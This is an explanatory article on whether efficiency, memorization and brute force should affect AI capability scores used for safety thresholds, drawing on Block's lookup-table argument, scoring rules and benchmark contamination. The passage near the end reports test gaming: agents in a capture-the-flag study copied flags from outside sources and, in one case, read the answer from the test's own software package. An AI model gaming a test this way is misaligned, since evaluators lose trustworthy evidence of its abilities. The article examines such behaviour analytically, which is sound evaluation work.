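# Should Compute and Sample Efficiency Count When Measuring AI Capability for Risk Thresholds?

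## What it means for efficiency to count in a capability measure

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. Many of these companies have also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company commits to adding further safeguards. By December 2025, nine of the twelve companies with published safety policies had such thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and lawmakers in California and the European Union had taken up the idea. "Capability" here means what a system can do with good prompts, suitable tools and enough resources, as opposed to what it usually does. Applying a threshold requires measuring capability, and it is not obvious whether that measurement should take efficiency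 into account. A system that succeeds by memorizing answers, trying every possibility, or consuming enormous amounts of data and computation may or may not deserve a lower score than one that gets the same result more efficiently.

Suppose a system is tested on 100 well-defended programs. For each one, it has to find a flaw and write working code that exploits it. The developer has decided that 50 successes call for stronger safeguards. Systems A and B each break 60 programs, but A spends about $5 of computation on each of the 100, while B spends about $5,000. They break the same number of programs, which favors giving them the same score. But almost anyone could pay for System A, whereas repeating System B's test would cost about half a million dollars. Some people would also call System A more intelligent, which may be right, but that is a different claim from saying that it is more dangerous.

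The two systems are invented, but the range of prices is realistic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model made by the AI company Anthropic found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000, and nobody could have known in advance which would succeed. The runs also produced several dozen other findings, so dividing the total cost among all the findings gives hundreds of dollars each. Anyone who wants cost to count has to choose among these prices. One option is cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), attributes this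 measure to the security company Irregular. By this measure, System A costs $8.33 per broken program and System B costs $8,333.

### How a capability threshold works

To set a threshold, developers and outside experts work out how a model might contribute to severe harm, then look for a test that bears on it. If they conclude that a lack of laboratory skill stops most novices from making a biological weapon, for example, the developer can test whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from an industry body, calls this a bottleneck assessment. It also describes a more demanding method, in which novices attempt a long stretch of a simulated attack with and without the model, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. If the result reaches the level the developer set beforehand,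 the safeguards are required. Anthropic's first policy tied capability levels to required protections in this way, though the company changed the policy substantially in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a high-level goal alone. Neither condition mentions money, computing time or the number of attempts. OpenAI placed a model at this level for the first time in *Path to Astra* (2026), after delaying parts of its development and release to strengthen protections against misuse and against unauthorized actions by the model. The framework's wording may change, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI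 is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising it.

A risk threshold sets a limit on the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An equivalent for AI might state that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The paper considers risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably enough to depend on them. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then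 base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

A capability threshold usually stands in for a judgment about risk. The price of an attack affects how many people can attempt it and how often, and therefore how likely the harm is. A developer could account for price either in the capability score or when deciding how high to set the threshold. Doing both would count the same fact twice, as when a developer lowers System B's score from 60 because its attacks are expensive and also raises the threshold from 50 for the same reason.

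### Several things called efficiency

Training compute is the total computation used to build a model. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a first filter, placing general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in a class with stricter duties. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses on a task. Evaluators often count it in dollars or in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's tests, for example, a model could use up to 50 million tokens on one attempt at a hacking task, at an average cost of about $10.

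The developer pays for training once, and whoever runs the model pays for inference every time. Regulation has dealt mostly with the former. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that existing rules on compute cover training thoroughly and inference only glancingly. Yet inference compute can change a test result with no change to the model at all. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds on 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to carry it over a threshold. (A plot of score against inference compute is a capability curve.)

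Compute efficiency is how much a system achieves per unit of computation. When OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the model took control of the software far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far fewer tokens. Sample efficiency is how few examples or trials a system needs to learn a new task.

A system can be sample-efficient without being compute-efficient, or the reverse. For example, a program might be given three messages and their scrambled versions, and have to learn how an unfamiliar device scrambles messages. It generates every procedure of up to twelve steps, with ten kinds of step to choose from. It runs all of these roughly 1.1 trillion procedures and keeps the shortest one that reproduces the three examples. This program is extremely sample-efficient but uses an enormous amount of compute.

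A simple spam filter, by contrast, uses little compute but a lot of data. It goes through a million messages that people have sorted into spam and ordinary mail, and counts how often each word appears in each group. At 200 words a message, that is 200 million additions, which is trivial for a laptop. But the filter would learn almost nothing from three messages. Penalizing compute would therefore count against the descrambler rather than the spam filter, and penalizing data would do the opposite. A scoring rule that penalizes inefficiency needs to specify which resource it means.

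Brute force means succeeding by trying very many possibilities with little guidance about which are promising. The standard example in computer security is fuzzing, in which researchers feed a program millions of randomly generated files and watch for crashes. A large, expensive search can still be guided, as the OpenBSD search was. Anthropic's model first rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, and the runs began with the most promising files. But a model that can work for longer can also do unguided search more easily. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported OpenAI's view that longer autonomous operation was making brute-force attacks possible.

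Memorization means succeeding through stored answers that would fail on altered or new tasks. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, gives a small example. An agent sees two binary digits and must choose between two actions. One digit determines the right action and the other is irrelevant. One version of the agent learns the rule, while another stores the correct action for each of the four combinations of digits. Both always choose correctly in training. Djordjevic then tested them in 1,000 environments with one to four irrelevant digits. The rule learner succeeded in 100% of the environments and the memorizer in 54%.

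Penalizing systems for the compute they use to answer would mostly miss memorization. Brute force uses its compute during the task, but a system that has memorized the answers did its work beforehand and may need almost no compute to respond, so it can look like the most efficient system in the test.

### Four rules for scoring

There are at least four ways to treat the resources behind a success. The names for them are this reference's own.

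- The **ceiling rule** scores the best performance that evaluators can find at any cost.
- The **budget rule** scores performance at a stated budget, such as what a particular kind of attacker could spend.
- The **discount rule** lowers the score according to the resources used.
- The **separate measure** leaves the capability score alone and reports efficiency beside it, with a threshold of its own if one is needed.

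The table applies them to Systems A and B, with a threshold of 50 for stronger safeguards. It assumes that System B breaks only 4 programs if the evaluators cap its spending at $100 a program. The discount subtracts ten points for each tenfold increase in spending above $1 a program.

| Rule | System A | System B | Which systems cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 60 | 60 | Both |
| Budget of $100 a program | 60 | 4 | A only |
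| Discount of 10 points per tenfold increase | 53 | 23 | A only |
| Separate measure | 60, at $8.33 per success | 60, at $8,333 per success | Both, with the costs on record |

The results in the middle rows depend on numbers that somebody has to choose. With a budget of $5,000 per program, System B scores 60 again. With a discount of two points instead of ten, it scores about 53 and crosses the threshold.

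Each rule has counterparts in practice or theory. AISI leans toward the ceiling rule when it asks for accurate estimates of the most a model can do instead of single scores at fixed budgets. Evaluators can only approach a ceiling, though, and AISI itself stopped at 50 million tokens. Trying to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, further training or more compute is called elicitation, and seven of the twelve company policies express an intention to do it fully.

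*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) is closer to the budget rule. It recommends that evaluators choose an attacker in advance and match their elicitation effort to that attacker's technical skill. The discount rule most resembles theories of intelligence such as that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. OpenAI's announcement about Astra is a partial example of the separate measure, since it reported greater capability and greater token efficiency as two findings but set no threshold for token efficiency.

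### What the measure is for

People measure capability for different purposes, and a rule that suits one may fail another.

Someone who wants to understand intelligence cares about how a system gets its answers, which is some reason to treat the rule learner and the memorizer differently even when their scores match. But theorists disagree about whether efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce further examples of it, judged by how hard they are to tell from the originals. Ng deliberately separates this ability from the efficiency of producing the examples, and accepts that systems that rely on memorization or exhaustive enumeration can qualify. Djordjevic includes limited resources in the definition but still puts capability and efficiency on separate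 axes, because a system can be highly capable but wasteful, or efficient but narrow.

If last year's model broke 40 programs and this year's breaks 60, a researcher tracking progress wants to know whether the methods improved or the new model just had ten times the compute. Testing both models at the same compute budget would help to answer that. Comparing their maximum performance would not, because better methods and more compute can both raise it.

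The decision to trigger safeguards should depend on whether a serious harm has become possible and how likely it now is. Working attack code that cost $5,000 to find does the same damage as code that cost $5, though fewer people can afford to look for it. System B's discounted score of 23 might be a fair assessment of its methods, but using that score as a safety trigger would leave System B below the threshold without any evidence that its 60 break-ins were less dangerous. Its ceiling score of 60 shows that the break-ins can happen, but a researcher couldn't use it to judge whether the method was any good, and a regulator couldn't use it to estimate how many attackers could afford the method.

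## Lookup tables and whether stored answers amount to intelligence

Giving a system a lower score because of how it succeeds assumes that two systems can do exactly the same things and still deserve different scores. The philosopher Ned Block defended a strong version of this assumption in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He described a machine that could hold an hour's conversation as sensibly as a person, and argued that it had no intelligence because it only looked up replies that people had written. The machine would need more storage than the universe can hold. Much of the debate since has been about whether this storage requirement matters, which amounts to asking whether efficiency belongs in the definition of intelligence.

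### Block's argument

Block was arguing against a view of intelligence that grew out of the Turing Test. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. He thought it silly to let whether a machine counts as intelligent depend on how gullible the judges are. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program of about 200 lines, played a psychiatrist by spotting words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. Yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

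Block therefore dropped the judge and assumed, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply. He could then state the definition he wanted to refute, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks.

Block deliberately used the word "capacity" rather than "disposition". In his usage, a disposition concerns what a system will do when given a certain input, while a capacity concerns what it will do when given that input and in the right internal state. Someone who is paralyzed or has decided to play dumb is not disposed to answer questions but still has the capacity to. Capability in AI testing is similar, since a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it.

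Now for the machine. An hour of typing can produce only a finite number of conversations. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing all the ones in which one party's replies are sensible throughout, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. The argument then runs as follows:

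1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity, because it holds a sensible reply to whatever the judge might type.
3. The machine is not intelligent. It has "the intelligence of a toaster", and whatever intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.
4. So intelligence is not just that capacity, and whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

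The argument depends mostly on the third step. Block supports it with a story about a man named Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones moves second against one and first against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. His brilliant play is not evidence that he is brilliant, because the grandmasters came up with the moves. Similarly, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

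Block thinks a machine programmed by people could have an intelligence of its own if it had general methods for learning and solving problems. He thinks the lookup table would be unintelligent even if it came into existence by cosmic accident, because it lacks a certain "richness" of information processing. He admits that he can't define this richness, and claims only to have found a clear case of something without it. He also allows that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could be intelligent. So his argument rules out one way of producing sensible replies as intelligent, but doesn't require any particular alternative. That might justify a penalty for pure retrieval, but it provides no scale for deducting points as a system uses more compute or data.

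### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block's Objection 6 is that the machine would be too large to exist. His rough estimate assumes that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's test uses about 100 of them. This gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The definition he is attacking is a claim about what intelligence is, so a single imaginable counterexample can refute it.

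This is a good reply to someone defending a definition, but it is much less useful for judging a real system, because a machine that can't exist can't explain any observed performance.

Block suggested that the machine might be physically possible. If matter somewhere were infinitely divisible, the machine's tapes might fit inside a human head. Or programmers might restrict the vocabulary, add some of ELIZA's tricks, and settle for matching ordinary people, who misread sentences and get bored. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) shows how little such restrictions would help. He limits the judge to messages of 500 characters, built from 10,000 common words with a small allowance for invented words and punctuation. That still leaves about 10<sup>367</sup> possible messages for a single turn, and fifty exchanges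 take the total past 10<sup>17,000</sup>. To cut the table down to a practical size while keeping the conversation sensible, programmers would have to solve hard research problems in AI, and the result would no longer be a table in any interesting sense.

### Adding efficiency to the definition

Objection 8, which Block credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, proposes making efficiency part of the definition of intelligence. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the constant threat of an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step in a task multiplies the work. If each step multiplies it by ten, three extra steps multiply it by a thousand. The objection would define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly while averting this explosion. Block's table would not meet that definition, so it would no longer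 be a counterexample to it.

Block's first answer is that anyone who adopts the new condition concedes his point that behavior alone does not settle whether a system is intelligent, because the condition concerns what happens inside the system. This seems right, and it applies to any discount for inefficiency, since two systems with identical outputs can get different scores only if the scorer looks at something besides the outputs. Still, cost is a rather shallow fact about a system's insides, since an evaluator can read it off a bill without knowing how the system works.

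His second answer is that "averting" an explosion could mean two things, and neither gives a good definition. If it means postponing the explosion long enough to handle the tasks actually set, then a table big enough for an hour's test might count as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion on tasks of any length, then people might not count as intelligent, because human thinking may also rely on methods that would explode on longer problems and work only because everyday problems are short.

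Block adds that the condition is ad hoc, and that someone could always find another counterexample. His own is a computer that imitates you by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Simulating a second hour means solving the same equations again, so there is no combinatorial explosion, but Block thought this machine was arguably unintelligent too. He only sketched an argument for this, and his view seems to have softened. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber reports that Block said in 2002 that a closely related claim in his original paper went too far.

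Shieber agrees that Block's machine refutes the original definition as a matter of logic, but he thinks Objection 8 only needs better wording. Following one line of conversation through the machine's table takes little work, but the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shieber therefore requires that a system reply sensibly without needing exponential storage. He says this condition isn't ad hoc, because it is a precise way of saying that the system hasn't memorized its replies, and memorization made Block's machine seem unintelligent.

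Shieber's wording also greatly weakens Block's worry about people. A chess player who considers every line of play may face work that multiplies with each move, but the storage their brain needs doesn't multiply with it. Similarly, the descrambling program described earlier does an exponential search, since each extra step in a procedure multiplies the candidates by ten, but it keeps only one short procedure, which also works on new messages. A rule against exponential storage would therefore not count against the program, though a rule against exponential search would.

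### How long a conversation a table could survive

That leaves the possibility of postponing the explosion. Block guessed that technical ingenuity might postpone it for long enough to imitate human conversation. Shieber worked out how long the laws of physics would allow. In 2007 he put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10<sup>200</sup> bits, which is enough for less than a minute of talk. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, refined the estimate with this formula:

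t = log<sub>2</sub>(αr<sup>3</sup>) / (kβ)

- **t** is the longest conversation the table can cover, in seconds, when k is 1.
- **r** is the radius of the sphere that holds the table, in light-seconds. A light-second is the distance light travels in a second, about 300,000 kilometers.
- **α** is the storage density. Shieber assumes one bit in every Planck volume, a cube roughly 10<sup>-35</sup> meters on a side, and calls this a gross overestimate. He includes the factor of 4π/3 for the volume of a sphere in α, so αr<sup>3</sup> is the total number of bits in the table.
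- **β** is the rate at which conversation produces information. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, it comes to 16.7 bits a second.
- **k** is the number of one-way signal trips across the machine that have to fit into the conversation. When k is greater than 1, the formula gives the time available for each trip.

A lookup table is impractical for long conversations because each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations the table has to cover. Ten bits allow 1,024 different conversations, and twenty allow more than a million. A table with N bits of storage can therefore cover conversations of only about log<sub>2</sub>N bits.

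For a table that fills the universe, Shieber takes r to be about 2.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> light-seconds. The table then holds about 5 × 10<sup>183</sup> bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, and 610 bits cover 36.6 seconds of conversation at 16.7 bits a second. A universe ten times as wide would have a thousand times the volume, which would extend the conversation by 0.6 seconds.

Even this is too generous, because a reply stored billions of light-years away would not arrive in time. If a signal has to cross the table's radius during the test, the radius in light-seconds can't exceed the length of the test in seconds. Shieber shrinks the sphere until the two are equal, at a radius of about 27 light-seconds and a test of about 27 seconds. Smaller, more realistic tables could cover only shorter tests.

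| Where the table is | Storage density | Longest conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring signal time | One bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| A sphere 27 light-seconds in radius | One bit per Planck volume | 27.1 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius | One bit per Planck volume | 23.1 seconds |
| A sphere one mile in radius | One terabit per cubic centimeter | 5.6 seconds |

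The same arithmetic applies to a computer file. A terabyte is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 43. A complete table of that size would cover less than three seconds of conversation, or about nine words. So a language model that fits in a terabyte and talks sensibly for an hour on any subject the questioner chooses is not Block's machine, though it may still have memorized the answers to many particular questions.

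A system without a complete lookup table may still lack a general ability, since it could pass a test by luck or because its programmers anticipated the questions. Shieber deals with luck by random sampling. If a system can handle fewer than half of all possible inputs and an examiner draws 100 at random, the chance that it gets more than 75 right is less than about 1 in 500. With 1,000 inputs, the chance that it gets more than 75% right falls to about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. But these odds hold only if the examiner chooses freely. If the examiner sticks to topics the programmers have prepared for, which Shieber compares to a "cooked demo", the transcript will look just as good but provide no evidence of a wider ability.

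Given weak assumptions about physics, his calculation removes Block's objection to the Turing Test for machines that could actually exist. It does not prove that every machine that passes is intelligent, and he allows that another objection might succeed.

### Adding by the book

Conversation is a messy example because nobody can say exactly what skill it requires. In *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque (2009) uses arithmetic instead. He was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man who understands no Chinese giving fluent replies in it by following a book of instructions. In Levesque's version, a person who can't add sits in a room with a book. People pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back each total.

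One possible book, Book A, is a lookup table for the sums of lists of twenty numbers. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The first number on the list gives the chapter, the second gives the section, and the last leads to the total. Somebody who uses this book is not adding. But Book A needs 10<sup>200</sup> entries, and by Levesque's generous estimate the universe has about 10<sup>100</sup> atoms. A shortened version with 10<sup>20</sup> entries wouldn't be much use either, because it would have only a 1 in 10<sup>180</sup> chance of covering a random list.

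Book B is a pamphlet containing a ten-by-ten table of the sums of every pair of single digits and a procedure that uses the table to add one digit to a three-digit number. A second procedure repeats this to total a column of twenty digits. A third goes through the ten columns from right to left, writing down the final digit of each total and carrying the rest. Levesque holds that anyone who memorizes Book B has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

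Books A and B both contain stored answers, so storage alone can't be the difference. Levesque tests this with a Book C, whose user has a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. That takes 10<sup>20</sup> entries, which he put at the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. The book explains how to combine these sums to total a longer list. Levesque still calls this addition, carried out in base ten billion instead of base ten. Unlike Book A, which is limited to its entries, Books B and C could handle longer lists and longer numbers with a few changes.

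The amount of storage matters in a different way, because a lookup table may be feasible for a narrow task but not for a broader one. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the device could supply every answer in one step, and Levesque would not say that its user knew how to add. Tests of dangerous abilities, many of which use a fixed set of questions, have the same problem, since any computer can store a few hundred answers.

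Levesque's examples also count against the view that a system has less skill the more storage or computation it uses. Book C uses far more storage than Book B, but both add. Schoolchildren learn a method of multiplication that takes on the order of n<sup>2</sup> operations for two n-digit numbers, while a method from 1962 takes about n<sup>1.58</sup>. The newer method is much faster on large numbers, but nobody would say the children are only partly multiplying. His argument is weaker when he returns to Chinese. He admits that people can only speak vaguely about what a book for Chinese would contain, and he asks why anyone should expect conversation to be easier to fake than sums.

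### Growth in cost, as opposed to price

The difference between Book A and Book B is an example of a distinction computer scientists use all the time. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) explains that theorists mostly ask how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Polynomial growth, such as n<sup>2</sup>, is usually manageable, while exponential growth, such as 2<sup>n</sup>, usually isn't. When n is 100, n<sup>2</sup> is 10,000 and 2<sup>n</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. Aaronson compares the gap to the one between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

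Critics of Searle had already used this distinction to argue about minds. They said that a giant lookup table wouldn't understand anything, but that no such table could exist. If a compact, efficient program could hold a conversation, they argued, one could explain its small size only by supposing that it represented abstract concepts and could learn and reason. Aaronson finds this reply very interesting, but notes that it would make one of two programs with exactly the same behavior sentient and the other not, because only the first could run with polynomial resources. He is "reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter" and draws a more limited conclusion. A lookup table for a conversation of bounded length is finite, so some possible program could pass the Turing Test, and anyone who thinks computers can't pass has to argue about the resources they would need.

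His caution is sensible. The critics reasonably treat a program's small size as a sign that it contains concepts and reasoning. That inference doesn't depend on the further claim that small size is what makes a program intelligent.

The distinction also has less to do with price than with how costs grow as targets get harder. System B, from the earlier example, costs a thousand times as much as System A, but that ratio might be the same at every level of difficulty. Aaronson regards modest gaps of this kind as too sensitive to the details of technology to matter much philosophically. Applying the lookup-table arguments to Systems A and B would require knowing how their costs changed as the attacks got longer.

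### Could the table be intelligent after all?

Everyone discussed so far has accepted that Block's table is no more intelligent than a toaster. McDermott thinks people reach this verdict too quickly, because they picture the trivial program that looks up replies and forget about the table. He asks where the table would come from. If actors wrote all the replies, talking to the machine would be like talking to the actors with a long delay, and the machine should not be eligible for the test. He therefore looks for a way to make the table without actors.

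Suppose scientists write a program that models a person's mind well enough to talk as that person would. If it runs for only an hour, it can pass through only a finite number of states. An automatic procedure could then, in principle, work out its reply at every point in every possible conversation and store the results. Programmers do this on a small scale when they replace a calculation with a table of precomputed values to save time. McDermott argues that if the original program has beliefs and intentions, we should grant them to the version that looks up stored replies too, because it would have "the same intelligence, just a shorter lifespan".

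A defender of Block could answer that the thinking took place while the procedure was filling in the table, and that only retrieval happens during the test. McDermott replies that any computer that runs for a limited time and never returns to an earlier state is also just following one branch of a tree of possible states, which describes the original program as well as the table. It is hard to say who is right without an account of what thinking requires. McDermott claims only that nobody can dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand, and he does seem to have shown that Block's toaster verdict needs more argument than Block gave it.

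Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent, but attributes this to its linguistic behavior rather than to the processes behind it. This is hard to defend for a fixed hour of typed messages, since the table holds a sensible reply to everything the judge could type. It is more plausible if the conversation can run past the hour or depend on what is happening in the room. Block would reply that a bigger table could handle these cases, because eyes and ears can distinguish only a finite number of inputs in a finite time. Evaluators might still prefer Ben-Yami's position, because if a lack of intelligence always shows up somewhere in behavior, broad enough testing could find it without looking inside the machine. Some definitions of intelligence, such as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, ignore inner workings.

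### What compactness is evidence for

McDermott and Block disagree about whether the table thinks, but they would agree that it has no replies left once the hour is over, while the program it came from could carry on. Block similarly concedes that people, in idealized conditions, probably have a capacity for open-ended conversation that his machine lacks. Levesque's Book A likewise has no entry for a list of twenty-one numbers.

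If a system gets many varied and unfamiliar cases right and is far too small to have stored the answers, it must be using some pattern that connects the cases. This is the most useful thing that compactness can indicate. Book B produces 10<sup>200</sup> correct totals from a few pages because it captures how addition works, so it can easily be extended to lists that its author never considered. McDermott mentions a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek, based on the same idea, to require any Turing Test candidate to be of reasonable size so that it would have to compress its information about the world.

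A system's small size is evidence of intelligence only when compared with the range of new cases the system can handle. ELIZA was tiny, but it rarely fooled anyone for long if they set out to explore what it could do. An evaluator who has new cases can test the system on them directly, so size is more helpful when new cases are scarce or when the evaluator suspects that the developer has seen the test.

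Suppose a third system, System C, also breaks 60 of the 100 programs in the earlier example, but does it with a stored list of 60 working attacks that human experts wrote. It has no method for finding flaws, so it would probably fail on a new program. System A, if it has a general method, would probably keep succeeding at about the same rate. Anyone forecasting what each system could do next year, or judging which is more intelligent, should therefore treat them very differently.

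But none of Block's premises is about harm. Jones's copied moves are as strong as a grandmaster's, and System C's attacks work as well as if it had invented them. Looking up an attack takes no skill and almost no resources, and anyone who copies the list can use it. The list stays dangerous until somebody repairs those 60 programs.

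## Memorized knowledge in tests of dangerous capability

Evaluators should mark System C down for its stored list of 60 attacks if the 100 test programs are meant to represent the thousands of others that an attacker might want to break. The list is useless against those other programs, so the score would be badly misleading. But if hospitals and power companies run the test programs, the 60 attacks are dangerous even though they were stored, and evaluators should not mark System C down for them.

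Evaluators can use a test item as a sample to estimate how a model would do on a wider class of tasks. An item can also be a hazard, meaning that a person could use the correct answer to cause harm, as with a working attack. Memorization makes an item unreliable as a sample, but it does not make a harmful answer any less dangerous.

### When the test has leaked

Researchers call a test contaminated when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data. This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs for models to fix, which developers widely used to track progress in autonomous programming. The bugs come from public projects, so the fixes are public too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task,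 the hidden grading tests required a parameter that the task description never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning showed that it knew about the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, a Claude model and a Gemini model about each bug. All three reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some bugs. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and called for more tests that experts write privately.

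Reciting a fix shows that a model has seen it, but not how much that raised the model's score. Comparing scores on original and altered tasks gives a better estimate. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports scores on 89 programming tasks and on versions of the same tasks with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the altered tasks were harder. Even if memorization explains the whole drop, both models kept more than four-fifths of their original scores, so most of their success did not depend on having seen the exact task.

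In the same paper, the researchers applied a harsher correction to four base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They let each model keep writing after it answered a test question, to see whether it would write out other questions from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of the problems in a well-known programming test, together with the reference solutions, and reproduced a typo. When the researchers marked every leaked question wrong, the model's average score over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and it dropped from first place among the four models to last.

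This correction probably goes too far, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it can also recite. ERNIE's score on the programming test fell from 100% to 3.66%, but the model can probably solve more than one simple programming problem in 27. The corrected score mostly reflects how little evidence of ability remains once the leaked items are removed, so measuring the model's actual ability would require new problems.

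### Rankings and thresholds

Contamination matters more for thresholds than for rankings. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the results of 47 public models on 3,691 questions with their results on reworded versions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. This is reassuring for a customer who wants the best model, but a threshold compares a score with a fixed line. If contamination raises every model's score by ten points, some models will cross that line without having become more capable. In models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions, the leak raised scores by about 19 percentage points on average.

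The 47 models are also fairly old. ERNIE's fall from first to last shows that rankings can change when one model's training data is much more contaminated than the others'. Contamination could therefore lead a developer to underestimate risk in what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment, in which the developer compares a new model with an earlier one that it judged safe to release. If the earlier model had memorized much of the test and the new one hadn't, the new model might score no higher despite being considerably more capable, and the developer might wrongly conclude that it was just as safe.

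Rewording the questions is an easy way to check for memorization, but a model may have memorized the reworded version too. Xiao and Cheng's comparison of original and reworded questions failed to detect models that researchers had trained on the reworded ones, while a comparison with newly written questions detected them. New questions are worth the extra effort if a threshold decision depends on the result.

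AI agents have also scored lower on new questions in tests of hacking ability. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents on capture-the-flag challenges, in which competitors break into a program or crack a code to find a hidden string of text called the flag. The agents solved 14.4% of a set of published challenges from past contests, but only 6.3% of the challenges in five live contests, which had no published solutions yet. The models were old by current standards. The live challenges may also have been harder, so memorization may not explain the whole gap.

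When Lee and colleagues gave one of the agents a web search tool, its success rate on the published challenges rose from about 13% to 24%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source. In one case it installed the test's own software package and read the answer from it. A copied flag gives no access to any real system, so counting it as a success provides no evidence of what the agent could do to a hospital's computers.

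Fresh test items deal with all of this without penalizing memorization. Evaluators choose questions whose answers the model can't have memorized, and they give full credit for every correct answer, however the model reached it. Discounting memorized answers would be much harder, because evaluators would have to guess how the model had produced each one.

### Taking hazardous knowledge out of the training data

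If stored knowledge contributes to what a model can do, removing it should make the model less capable. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. The strongest filter removed about 8% of the main training set by dropping every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The models were otherwise the same. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small by current standards.

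The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. High scores on the original test didn't always reflect knowledge, since always choosing the longest of the four answers gives a score of 46%. Before using the test, the researchers removed 405 of its 1,273 questions because three language models had all answered them correctly when they could see only the answer choices. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each possible answer separately and never sees the list of choices.

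| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
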